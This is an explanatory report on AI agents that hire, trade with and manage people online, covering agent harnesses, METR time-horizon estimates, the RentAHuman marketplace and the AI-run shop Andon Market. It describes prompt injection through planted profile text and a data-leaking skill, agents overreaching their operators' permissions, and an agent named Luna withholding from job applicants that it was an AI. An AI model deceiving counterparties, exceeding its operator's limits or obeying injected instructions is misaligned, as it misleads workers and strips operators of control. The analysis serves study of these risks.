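# AI agents that hire, trade with and deceive people online

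## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on the internet?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a means of payment or a program for running code, so that it can take actions as well as write text. The chatbots that became common in 2023 stop after answering a question, while an agent keeps working towards a goal. For example, it can write to a supplier, fill in a form, order stock or offer a stranger money for an afternoon's work. Since late 2025, free software has let private individuals as well as companies run these agents, and some agents now post jobs, direct staff, trade, and write to people who never chose to deal with a machine.

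An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it a goal and holds its accounts. The counterparty is the person on the other side of the agent's message, job or deal, who may not know that software wrote to them. Much of the argument about agents online is about how far a particular act came from the operator and how far from the model, and answering that requires some understanding of how agents work.

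### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email. A second program, called a harness or scaffold, carries out these actions for it. The harness gives the model a text containing standing instructions, the operator's goal and a list of tools, with a short description of each tool and the format for calling it. The model responds with either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. A call to "send email", for example, includes an address, a subject and a body. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text, such as a delivery notice, the contents of a page or an error message. It then gives the model the whole text again, and the model produces the next call. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no call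 in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

We say here that an agent "chose" a step when the step came from the model's output and nobody else had specified it. We use the word without assuming that the model has or lacks wishes.

The agent's memory is mostly this growing text, as the model itself does not usually change from one step to the next. When the text becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness cuts or summarises the older parts. Many harnesses also keep notes in files and load them again in later sessions. An instruction such as "ask me before paying anyone" may be stored in this text, where a careless summary can remove it. A spending cap that the harness or the bank enforces still applies, whatever the text contains.

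What an agent can do online depends on what its operator gives it, such as an email address, a phone number that can receive login codes, a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet. Some websites also offer an API, which lets other programs send them instructions without using a web page. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that language models use to call outside services. Payment protocols similarly standardize how software buyers pay.

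OpenClaw, the harness behind many of the cases of 2026, is free and open-source. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay, and by March 2026 it had about 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It runs on the user's own machine and connects to an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, so the harness and the model usually come from different makers. The user gives it orders through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. Users can extend it by installing "skills", folders of written instructions that explain how to do a particular job and which tools to call. OpenClaw needs broad permissions over email, calendars and other accounts to be of much use, and these permissions are also its main weakness. The agent can mistake a hostile instruction in a web page or an email for one from the user,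 an attack known as prompt injection. Skills can also be a risk. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party one and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, is easier to install but still leaves the sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, off by default.

### One errand, from instruction to paid worker

Suppose that Ruth is abroad and a registered parcel is waiting for her at a post office downtown. She asks her agent to have it collected by Friday for no more than $40. The example is invented, but RentAHuman, a website through which agents can hire people, carried a listing for this kind of pick-up, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

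The agent's first call searches Ruth's mailbox and returns the post office's notice, which gives a tracking number and says that anyone collecting for her must bring a letter with her signature. The next call opens the redelivery page, which requires a password the agent doesn't have. That failure goes back into the text, and in its next output the model drops redelivery and drafts a $25 bounty, a paid task for which people apply. The harness pauses and shows Ruth the draft, because she has set it to ask before it publishes anything. She approves it. Three people apply, and the agent compares their profiles and writes to Dennis, who lives nearby. It asks Ruth for the letter, which she signs on her phone, and forwards it to him. Dennis queues, collects the parcel, leaves it with Ruth's neighbour and sends a photograph of the label. The agent checks the tracking number on the label against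 the notice, releases the $25 and reports back to Ruth.

Ruth could have stepped in before the agent posted the listing, chose Dennis or made the payment. She could also have switched off every prompt and heard nothing until Friday. The marketplace could have removed the listing, Dennis could have declined, and the clerk could have rejected the letter. But none of them knew what Ruth had asked for, so they couldn't have noticed if the agent had strayed from it.

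### Four questions and three grades of autonomy

Ruth set the goal of the whole errand, but who chooses each step, who approves it and who carries it out all change along the way.

| Step | Who chose it | Who approved it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Agent | Nobody at the time; Ruth had given it access | Agent |
| Publish the $25 bounty | Agent | Ruth | Agent |
| Pick Dennis from three applicants | Agent | Nobody | Agent |
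| Sign the letter | Agent, following the post office's rule | Ruth | Ruth |
| Collect the parcel | Agent | Ruth, through the letter | Dennis |
| Release the payment | Agent | Nobody at the time; it fell under Ruth's limit | Agent |

Autonomy here means the share of the steps between goal and outcome that the agent chose and carried out without human approval. Three of the table's six rows qualify, or half. That figure is not reliable, because it depends on what counts as a step, and counting each page load would make it much higher. The table is more useful for showing that "an AI hired a man to fetch a parcel" and "a woman hired a man to fetch a parcel, using software" can both fairly describe the same events.

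Each step an agent takes falls into one of three grades, and one errand can contain all three. In *tool use*, a human decides and the agent executes, as when Ruth writes the listing, sets the fee, picks Dennis, and has the agent do the posting and paying. In *delegation*, as in the errand above, Ruth sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it within her limits. *Overreach* is any step outside what the operator allowed. If the agent had pasted a scan of Ruth's signature from an old lease into the letter, or had offered Dennis $60, that step would have been overreach even though the parcel arrived and Ruth was pleased.

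Delegation and overreach are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Ruth gave the agent access to the folder with the lease in it but never mentioned her signature. Access alone doesn't seem to amount to permission to sign, just as a house-sitter with a key to the desk has no authority to sign cheques. A better standard is what the operator's instructions state or plainly imply, though there may be no definite answer if the operator wrote three vague words and turned off every prompt. Even explicit approval may not settle the question, because a person who clicks "approve" for the fortieth time that day may not have considered what they were approving.

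The operator nearly always sets the agent's goal, but prompt injection is a reason to check. If one of the applicants had planted a line in his profile telling any agent that read it to pay a deposit in advance, and Ruth's agent had paid, the agent would have been serving a stranger's goal with Ruth's money. The payment would still be overreach from her side, but anyone who left the stranger out of the account would be blaming the model for what was largely a fraud.

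### Why outsiders cannot tell

Dennis sees a listing, some messages and a payment, all of which could have come from Ruth herself or from a simple script that posts the same text every Monday without a language model. If the marketplace's records show that the listing came in through an API or MCP, they establish that software submitted the job (programmatic posting), but not whether an AI decided to submit it. Settling that would take the original instruction and the records of tool calls and approvals. The operator has this evidence, and the companies whose services the agent used have some of it. Even a published log can mislead if it leaves out the standing instructions, because an agent that seems to have come up with a bold plan on its own may have been told to take bold action.

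People can also be mistaken for agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for agents, in January 2026, and humans had infiltrated it within about a week. An odd or menacing post there might have come from a model acting unprompted, a model whose owner had asked for something menacing, or a person posting for fun.

People who describe these events publicly rarely have a reason to understate how autonomous the agent was. Companies that sell agents, and marketplaces that want agents as customers, profit when people believe that agents already manage on their own. Critics who warn of machines out of control have a stronger case if the agent acted alone, and journalists have a better story. An operator whose agent has insulted or cheated someone can also avoid more of the blame if the agent did more by itself. Some parties have the opposite incentive, such as a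 vendor whose cautious customers want to hear that a person checks everything. But in general, a claim of full autonomy from any of these parties needs evidence beyond the claim itself.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

How much an agent could do alone is a separate matter, and the best-known measure of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR gives people and agents the same tasks and fits a logistic curve for each agent. In its usual form the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

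p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where *a* reflects the agent's general ability and *b* how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which p(t) = 0.5, that is, e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). Neither figure is the time for which an agent can run unattended, a common misreading; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does a horizon guarantee anything about a particular task. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

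Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the headline result second-hand from The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not specify the success rate behind this figure. The figure is also less certain than the older ones. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable values above 16 hours, and although the new set includes much longer tasks, the human completion times for it are mostly estimates. The doublings may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data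 for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

For dealings with strangers, the larger problem is that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have answers that a program can usually check. METR points out that most jobs require interaction with other people and have no automatic score, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. The November update added some work that calls for judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and that its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

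Figures from ordinary work are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, while an insider may need a fraction of that time, but Naam argues that this accounts for a factor of ten at most. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

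None of these studies measured anything like Ruth's parcel. A person could do her agent's share of the task in perhaps half an hour of searching and messaging, which is somewhat longer than nine minutes but much shorter than a working week. If the agent failed, it would probably be because of a password page, an applicant who took the money and vanished, or a clerk who distrusted the letter. A benchmark of coding problems provides little evidence of how well an agent would handle these obstacles.

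## How do AI agents hire people online, and how much of it happens?

RentAHuman opened at the start of February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for work that needs a human body. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half by having an AI model write the code, and launched it with Patricia Tani. Within about two weeks, they claimed 539,000 registered workers. It is hard to tell how many of those workers an agent ever hired, because the company publishes sign-up numbers but says little about finished jobs.

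### From profile to payment

A worker creates a profile with skills, a location and an hourly rate. This is free, although workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). An operator connects an agent through the site's MCP server or its API, which accepts requests from any program that has a key. People can also hire workers through a browser.

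Suppose an agent needs a photograph of a shopfront. It searches worker profiles by location, skill and price, and can contact or book a suitable person directly. If no one stands out, it posts a bounty with a description, the price per worker and the number of workers needed. A courier job needs one worker, while a bounty for following an Instagram page might seek 500 at $1 each. People apply, and the agent or its operator chooses among them. The platform holds the requester's money in escrow during the job. The worker takes the photograph and uploads it as proof, often with a timestamp or location data. Once the requester accepts the proof, the platform takes its cut and releases the rest as cryptocurrency, as site credit or through the payment company Stripe.

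A person can take over at any of these steps. By December 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, was written mostly for human customers. Its instructions were to set the task, choose a worker, review the evidence and approve the payment. Letting an agent choose the worker had become one option.

### Who posts the bounties?

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) was the first study to measure who uses the site to hire. The two independent researchers downloaded all 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Each record contained an account identifier whose prefix depends on how the poster logged in. The server seems to assign the prefix, so posters probably can't fake it. The web interface accounted for 204 bounties, the API for 52 and MCP for 47, so 99 bounties (32.7%) came through the API or MCP.

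The programmatic posts also showed three signs of automation. First, they came in bursts, with a median gap of 240 seconds between posts, compared with 2,021 seconds for posts from the web. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Second, some accounts reused their wording, and Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of near-identical titles across the whole set. Third, some bounties contained callback addresses, which are web addresses where workers were to submit results for a program to read.

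A few of these callbacks pointed to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of an automated process running on the poster's machine, which seems right. But a worker who opened such a link would have reached their own computer, and the poster would not have received the result. It looks as though software wrote the text and nobody checked it.

All of this is good evidence that software posted the jobs, but as with the listing Dennis saw, it doesn't show who decided to post them. Someone who tells Claude to "post these twenty jobs" will also produce a burst of bounties through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a programmatic channel doesn't strictly imply an autonomous AI.

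The paper calls 32.7% a lower bound because it counts a program that drives a browser as a web user. The figure is a lower bound on the share of bounties posted by programs, but it isn't a bound in either direction on the share that agents decided to post. That share could be close to zero or, if many agents used browsers, higher than 32.7%.

The number may not be stable even as a measure of programmatic posting. Five accounts made 49 of the 99 posts, so a few users could change it substantially. More than half of all bounties dated from the launch week, 5 to 9 February, and the programmatic share fell to 24.3% after that.

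A different problem may have made the percentage too low, since many of the "bounties" weren't jobs. Wilkins's *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* described a board full of people advertising themselves, among them a Swiss architect and someone who offered to do anything. Mehta and Deshkumar didn't remove such posts before calculating their percentage. In a later sample, about a fifth of the listings weren't jobs. If the same was true in February, and all of those posts came from the web, the programmatic share of real jobs was about 41%.

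For the later sample, in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing promotions, offers of services and posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything left 779 jobs. RentAHuman labelled the requester as an agent or bot in 71 of them, and the single listing from a rival site brought the total to 72, or 9.2%. These 72 listings came from only 20 display names.

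The 32.7% in the first study is based on login routes and the 9.2% in the second on labels that users or platforms had chosen, so the difference doesn't show a fall. The labels were almost useless in February, when the site marked 300 of the 303 posters as "human", including all 99 that had used the API or MCP. The agent labels in May might mean only that more posters had begun to fill in the field.

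*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, calls for replication on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises about prevalence. But two rival platforms have had few listings to study. When YeckehZaare looked in May, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four postings.

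### Six kinds of abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly interested in what the bounties asked people to do. Each read all 303 separately and marked those that raised a security concern, and then they discussed their disagreements. If they still couldn't agree on a bounty, they left it out of the abuse count. They sorted those they counted into six classes.

| Class | Bounties | What requesters wanted |
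|---|---|---|
| Credential fraud | 8 | Large numbers of accounts with other companies |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | Someone to pose as another person, for example in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photographs of places, facts confirmed by phone, a named person found |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid follows and comments |
| Authentication circumvention | 1 | Help with one-time login codes |
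| Referral fraud | 5 | Registrations through referral links |

The fraud cases are clear, but reconnaissance, the largest class, is much looser. It includes bounties for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours and for taking GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that someone could use the same pipeline to check when a particular person is at home, and the worker would see nothing odd in the request. The risk is real, but counting a call to a library as abuse makes the site look more criminal than its jobs justify.

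This kind of abuse existed long before agents could hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies which found that about 30% of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved work such as creating accounts or manipulating social media, a higher share than they found on RentAHuman. The clearest offers of impersonation and mass account creation that they quote came through the web interface, so a person probably typed them.

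Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish three types of adversary. The *malicious human operator* uses the API or MCP to carry out an ordinary scheme faster, and the data contained direct evidence of this. The *autonomous agent with misaligned goals* hires people in ways that its operator didn't expect or approve, which we have called overreach. They consider this type "partially observed". The *compromised agent* hires people for an attacker because of a prompt injection. Mehta and Deshkumar found no example of this type.

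Their evidence for misaligned agents is weak. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven bounties for software and design work, possibly without the developer noticing. An agent called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. The records don't include the operator's instructions in either case, and the man in Barcelona may well have asked for the drink himself.

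Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for signs such as suspicious keywords, contact outside the platform, or many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 bounties, 51 of which the researchers had judged abusive. But they wrote the rules after labelling the bounties and tested them on the same 303, so the result is weak evidence of how the rules would do on new posts, and posters could also change their wording. The exercise is more convincing as a criticism of the site, where a bounty that openly asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords had stayed up for its full run.

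### Do the paper's numbers add up?

The counts by channel add up to 303, but several of the paper's other figures conflict.

| Quantity | First figure | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Jobs filled | 295 of 303 bounties (97.4%) | 0.8% of places |
| Abusive bounties | 35 across the six classes | 51 in the screening test |
| Jobs that require presence on site | 14 | 8.3% of bounties, or about 25 |
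| Agreement between coders | Kappa of 0.86 | 24 disagreements, which allow 0.84 at most |

The lower figure for applications is probably right, because it is the sum of the three channels and matches the paper's rate of 5.3 applications per 100 views.

The 97.4% figure is almost certainly a mistake. The 303 bounties offered 12,049 places in total. According to the paper's text, nine bounties accounted for 194 of the 295 "fills", so 295 must be a count of places, which makes the share filled about 2.4%. The paper's table gives 0.8%, or roughly 96 places, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The text also attributes 42 fills to single-place bounties with the status "assigned", although only 39 bounties had that status.

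The abuse counts are harder to correct. Two bounties belong to two classes each, so the 35 cases may be only 33 different bounties. The screening test must also have used a broader set of abusive bounties than the six classes, because its rule for many places at a low price caught 34 on its own. That rule could not have caught the impersonation and login-code bounties, which never offered more than one place, and the other four classes contain only 30 bounties. Between 11% and 17% of the bounties were abusive, depending on which set is used.

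The agreement figure can be checked with a little algebra. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. With 24 disagreements in 303, p_o is 0.921. Kappa is then highest if each coder flags about half of the bounties, which makes p_e about 0.5 and κ about 0.84. If both coders flagged around 17%, as the count of 51 suggests, p_e is 0.72 and κ also comes to about 0.72. This is still decent agreement, and it doesn't undermine the classes, but it isn't the agreement that the paper reports.

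The median of $25 per worker that the abstract gives for the six kinds of abuse is actually the median for all bounties, including legitimate ones. The medians for the individual kinds of abuse range from $1 for social media manipulation to $60 for help with login codes.

### How many people got work?

On the day Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded 303 bounties from RentAHuman, its home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in those 303. They suspect that the site was counting every place it had ever offered. The exact match makes it more likely that it was counting only the places in current bounties. Becher's figure for March, 11,300, also supports this, because it was lower than February's and a running total shouldn't fall.

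The press reported several versions of this number. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* reported nearly 11,000 tasks on offer, while IT-Administrator's *RentAHuman.ai* reported more than 11,000 completed jobs.

The 539,000 sign-ups come to about 45 people for each place on a bounty. The imbalance was even greater in the site's first week, when it had more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. The 45-to-1 ratio still understates the imbalance, because a single $1 bounty could contribute 500 places and only 168 of the 303 bounties were still open.

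The sign-ups may be inflated too. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by Eva Wolfangel for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded 500,000 profiles and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. That would leave perhaps 100,000 people and a ratio nearer 8 to 1.

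Every profile that Helm downloaded also showed zero "total bookings". Artificial Studio concludes that nobody had completed a job, but this may go too far, because the site handles direct bookings and bounties separately, and Mehta and Deshkumar found 39 bounties assigned to workers and at most a few hundred filled places. Artificial Studio's account is also second-hand, and the company uses it to advertise its own AI tools. It also calls the whole site a scheme to sell a valuable domain name, citing Liteplo's boast about the "most profitable domain trade of the decade". But the company behind the site was still operating months later, with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, which fits badly with a quick sale.

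In March Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. Three weeks earlier, the public data had shown 295 filled places, or about 96 if the paper's table is right. In that table, requesters who posted by API filled 0.4% of their places, and those who used MCP filled 0.3%. If these requesters had posted all 12,049 places, they would have filled about 50 at those rates. That is a generous upper limit on how many places agents had filled through visible programmatic bounties by then, since some of those requesters were surely people. It leaves out direct bookings, deleted bounties and deals made elsewhere. Tani's figure could include all of these, but she didn't publish the records behind it.

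For the second half of 2026, there is data on sign-ups but very little on jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) repeated the platform's claim of more than 776,000 people in July. By December the home page listed 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped, but it gave no number of completed or paid jobs. YeckehZaare's sample doesn't show how many jobs were completed either. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of its 981 listings, but a cancelled listing could be anything from an abandoned experiment to a job done off the site, and the public data didn't include payments.

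The company's income doesn't show how much hiring happens either. In his profile on the investor's site, Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The only subscription Becher describes is the $9.99 one for workers, and about 2,000 of those would account for the whole sum. If the money came from those subscriptions, it came from people looking for work and isn't evidence that agents hired them. Artificial Studio reports that Helm contacted hundreds of users, including some who had paid for verification, and none had received a job.

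The same profile shows that the business has changed. The three-person company now lists recordings of household chores for training robots, photographs taken inside shops, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Much of this is companies paying people to help build AI, a practice older than AI hiring people. The site's jobs have also become more physical. In February, 91.7% of bounties could be done remotely, while in May, 48.5% of jobs involved some physical action. These measures overlap because some jobs, such as folding laundry on camera, are both remote and physical.

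### Two days without pay, and a lobster

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on RentAHuman in its second week, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). No agent contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. He also applied for jobs himself, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, but heard nothing back about one that offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He finally accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them. The contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

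Every job Rogers tried involved advertising an AI start-up, and Becher notes that human founders were managing some of the supposedly autonomous bots. Wilkins quotes Rogers calling the site "an extension of the circular AI hype machine". One reporter's experience over two days can't establish how most workers fared, but it is consistent with the tiny share of openings that had been filled.

Many of the jobs that people did complete publicized the idea of the site. The Decoder reported at the launch that an early bounty offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The site later displayed a man with a similar sign at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. An AI may have hired the person holding the sign, but the job was done for whoever wanted the attention.

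The lobster release of March 2026 is better documented. For *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, Wilkins corresponded with the anonymous operators of an agent called Lobsty Klawfman. They said the agent ran on Claude Sonnet and came up with the idea of paying someone to return a wild-caught lobster to the sea. They also said it emailed many of about 70 candidates and picked Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico. Alvarez rented a dinghy, released the lobster and posted pictures on X.

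The agent couldn't see photographs or video, so its operators told it what they showed. When they said the footage had missed the moment of release, the agent publicly scolded Alvarez. The operators had also stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster would be well looked after. Wilkins had no logs to check their account against, but even by that account, people did the checking that payment normally depends on.

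The payment may then have gone wrong. The agent announced that Alvarez's $270 had left escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had received nothing after two days of work. The operators replied that they had sent the money and suggested that RentAHuman was at fault, since it "barely works for human users". Even if the site's records showed that the money had left escrow, that would not settle who was right.

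### Agents on Upwork

Agents also try to hire on sites built for human clients. Hayden Brown, chief executive of Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, described this to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*. Clients ask their agents for something the agents can't do, and the agents then try to open an Upwork account and post a job. Brown said the volume was small and the agents were bad at hiring because they often didn't clearly understand the work they were hiring for.

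This is closer to delegation than most of what happened on RentAHuman, where posters often came to try out the idea of an AI employer. Brown didn't say how many attempts there were, how many succeeded, or how Upwork recognises an agent. She also has a commercial interest, because Upwork planned to offer human freelancers paired with agents after experiments in which adding a freelancer raised completion rates by 70% or more. Her account doesn't show that agents can't hire, and one did recruit staff for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco.

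### What workers know about the job

In February, a worker who looked up a requester on RentAHuman would nearly always have seen the label "human". The account behind 20 of the MCP bounties used three different names. A worker would have learned little even from an accurate label, because a listing describes the immediate task but not its purpose. For example, someone asked to phone a library about its opening hours can't tell whether the requester is writing a tourist guide or planning a burglary.

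Workers can also believe that an AI hired them when a person did. According to Artificial Studio, Wolfangel spoke to three people who had publicly said that a bot called Memeothy hired them through RentAHuman. All three had contacted the bot first and made their deals by direct message on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week and proposed moving the conversation to X, which suggests a person was writing them.

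Requesters ask for a lot of information about workers. In YeckehZaare's sample, 30.9% of jobs required proof of identity, 24.4% involved signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account, and 19.4% called for work, availability or evidence more than once. Some of these requirements were the job itself and others were only proof that the worker had done it, but the study didn't separate the two.

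YeckehZaare also compared the jobs by type of requester. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% asked for at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, against 55.3% of those labelled human. Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings, and all 30 asked for at least one of the three. Within the same job categories, the odds of such a request were 3.9 times as high for agent-labelled listings. Without fieldwork, that ratio falls to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 4.3, which includes no difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents demand more because they can't see the result for themselves. YeckehZaare chose it after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis.

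Escrow offers little protection if the worker does the job while applying for it. Mehta and Deshkumar tested this by having one of them apply for a bounty to follow an Instagram page, follow the page and send a screenshot. The requester got the follow but never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost" and think it is common, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked as completed had no filled places. Some of those requesters may have collected free work this way, but others may have closed a test post, given up, or paid someone outside the site. One unpaid follow isn't enough to estimate the proportions.

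Nobody has asked a representative group of these workers what they did, what they earned or whom they thought they were working for. YeckehZaare collected no data from workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar's only evidence of workers' experience was their own application. RentAHuman's server already records whether a bounty came through a browser, an API key or MCP, and Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing applicants this on the listing.

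## What happens when an AI agent manages employees?

An AI agent called Luna manages the staff of Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Unlike RentAHuman workers, who do one task for a requester, the shop's employees have shifts and wages, and they message Luna every day. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents with real money, operates the shop, which opened on 1 April 2026. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded the lab in 2023. In August 2026 the lab announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. The case is better documented than anything on RentAHuman, although most of the documentation comes from the lab.

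Andon Labs leased the shop's premises for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). SFist (2026) reported that the founders didn't expect the business to make much money. Luna also has an email account, a phone line and still images from a security camera. Staff write to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and customers speak to it on a corded telephone in the shop.

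Lab staff monitor Luna closely. One of them, Leah Stamm, was Luna's main contact, and a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks them. The lab can then intervene through Slack. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name about two weeks after the opening, describes Luna as more independent. It says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, while a "Board" deals with broken tools and strategic doubts. Readers of the forum Hacker News had asked for logs separating the human decisions from Luna's, but the post gave examples instead, such as orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule.

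### Hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after just one call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It hired Felix Johnson and a colleague named Kaia. By the time of the dismissal it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires (2026), which spoke to one who had worked there part-time from the start.

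Luna also found contractors and painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Bloomberg report that bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* summarises in Ukrainian.

Whether applicants knew they were talking to an AI depended on what they asked. Andon Labs' launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, reports that Luna chose not to disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna as saying that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. But when an applicant remarked that the camera was off and no face was visible, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. The accounts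 are compatible if Luna left the fact out of the adverts, usually didn't volunteer it in interviews, and admitted it when the subject came up.

Leaving it out fits our definition of deception, because the omission gave applicants a false belief and helped Luna fill the jobs. The quoted explanation is weaker evidence of why it happened than it looks, because a model asked for its reasons can produce plausible ones afterwards, whatever led to the original output. None of these accounts gives the number of applicants who finished an interview without knowing, though the lab could presumably count them from its records.

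SUCCESS reports that Luna set pay $2 an hour lower for women than for the man it hired. The Next Web's much fuller account doesn't mention this, and with two or three employees a single negotiation could produce such a gap. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a post on LobsterBlog, an anonymous blog that relays the lab's research second-hand, says the lab's agents raised their pay offers when people asked. That could explain the gap, because a manager that does this will pay more to whoever is more willing to ask, even if it never considers anyone's sex.

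### What went wrong in the shop

The day after the opening, Luna lost track of the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with Yelp's location menu. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Luna couldn't reproduce its own design for the shop's logo, so the moon face came out slightly different on each piece of merchandise.

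Most of these mistakes cost only money, but some also left the staff unable to do their jobs. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept cash or a card because nobody had authorised it, whereas a human manager who stepped out would normally leave someone able to take payment. The purchase then took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

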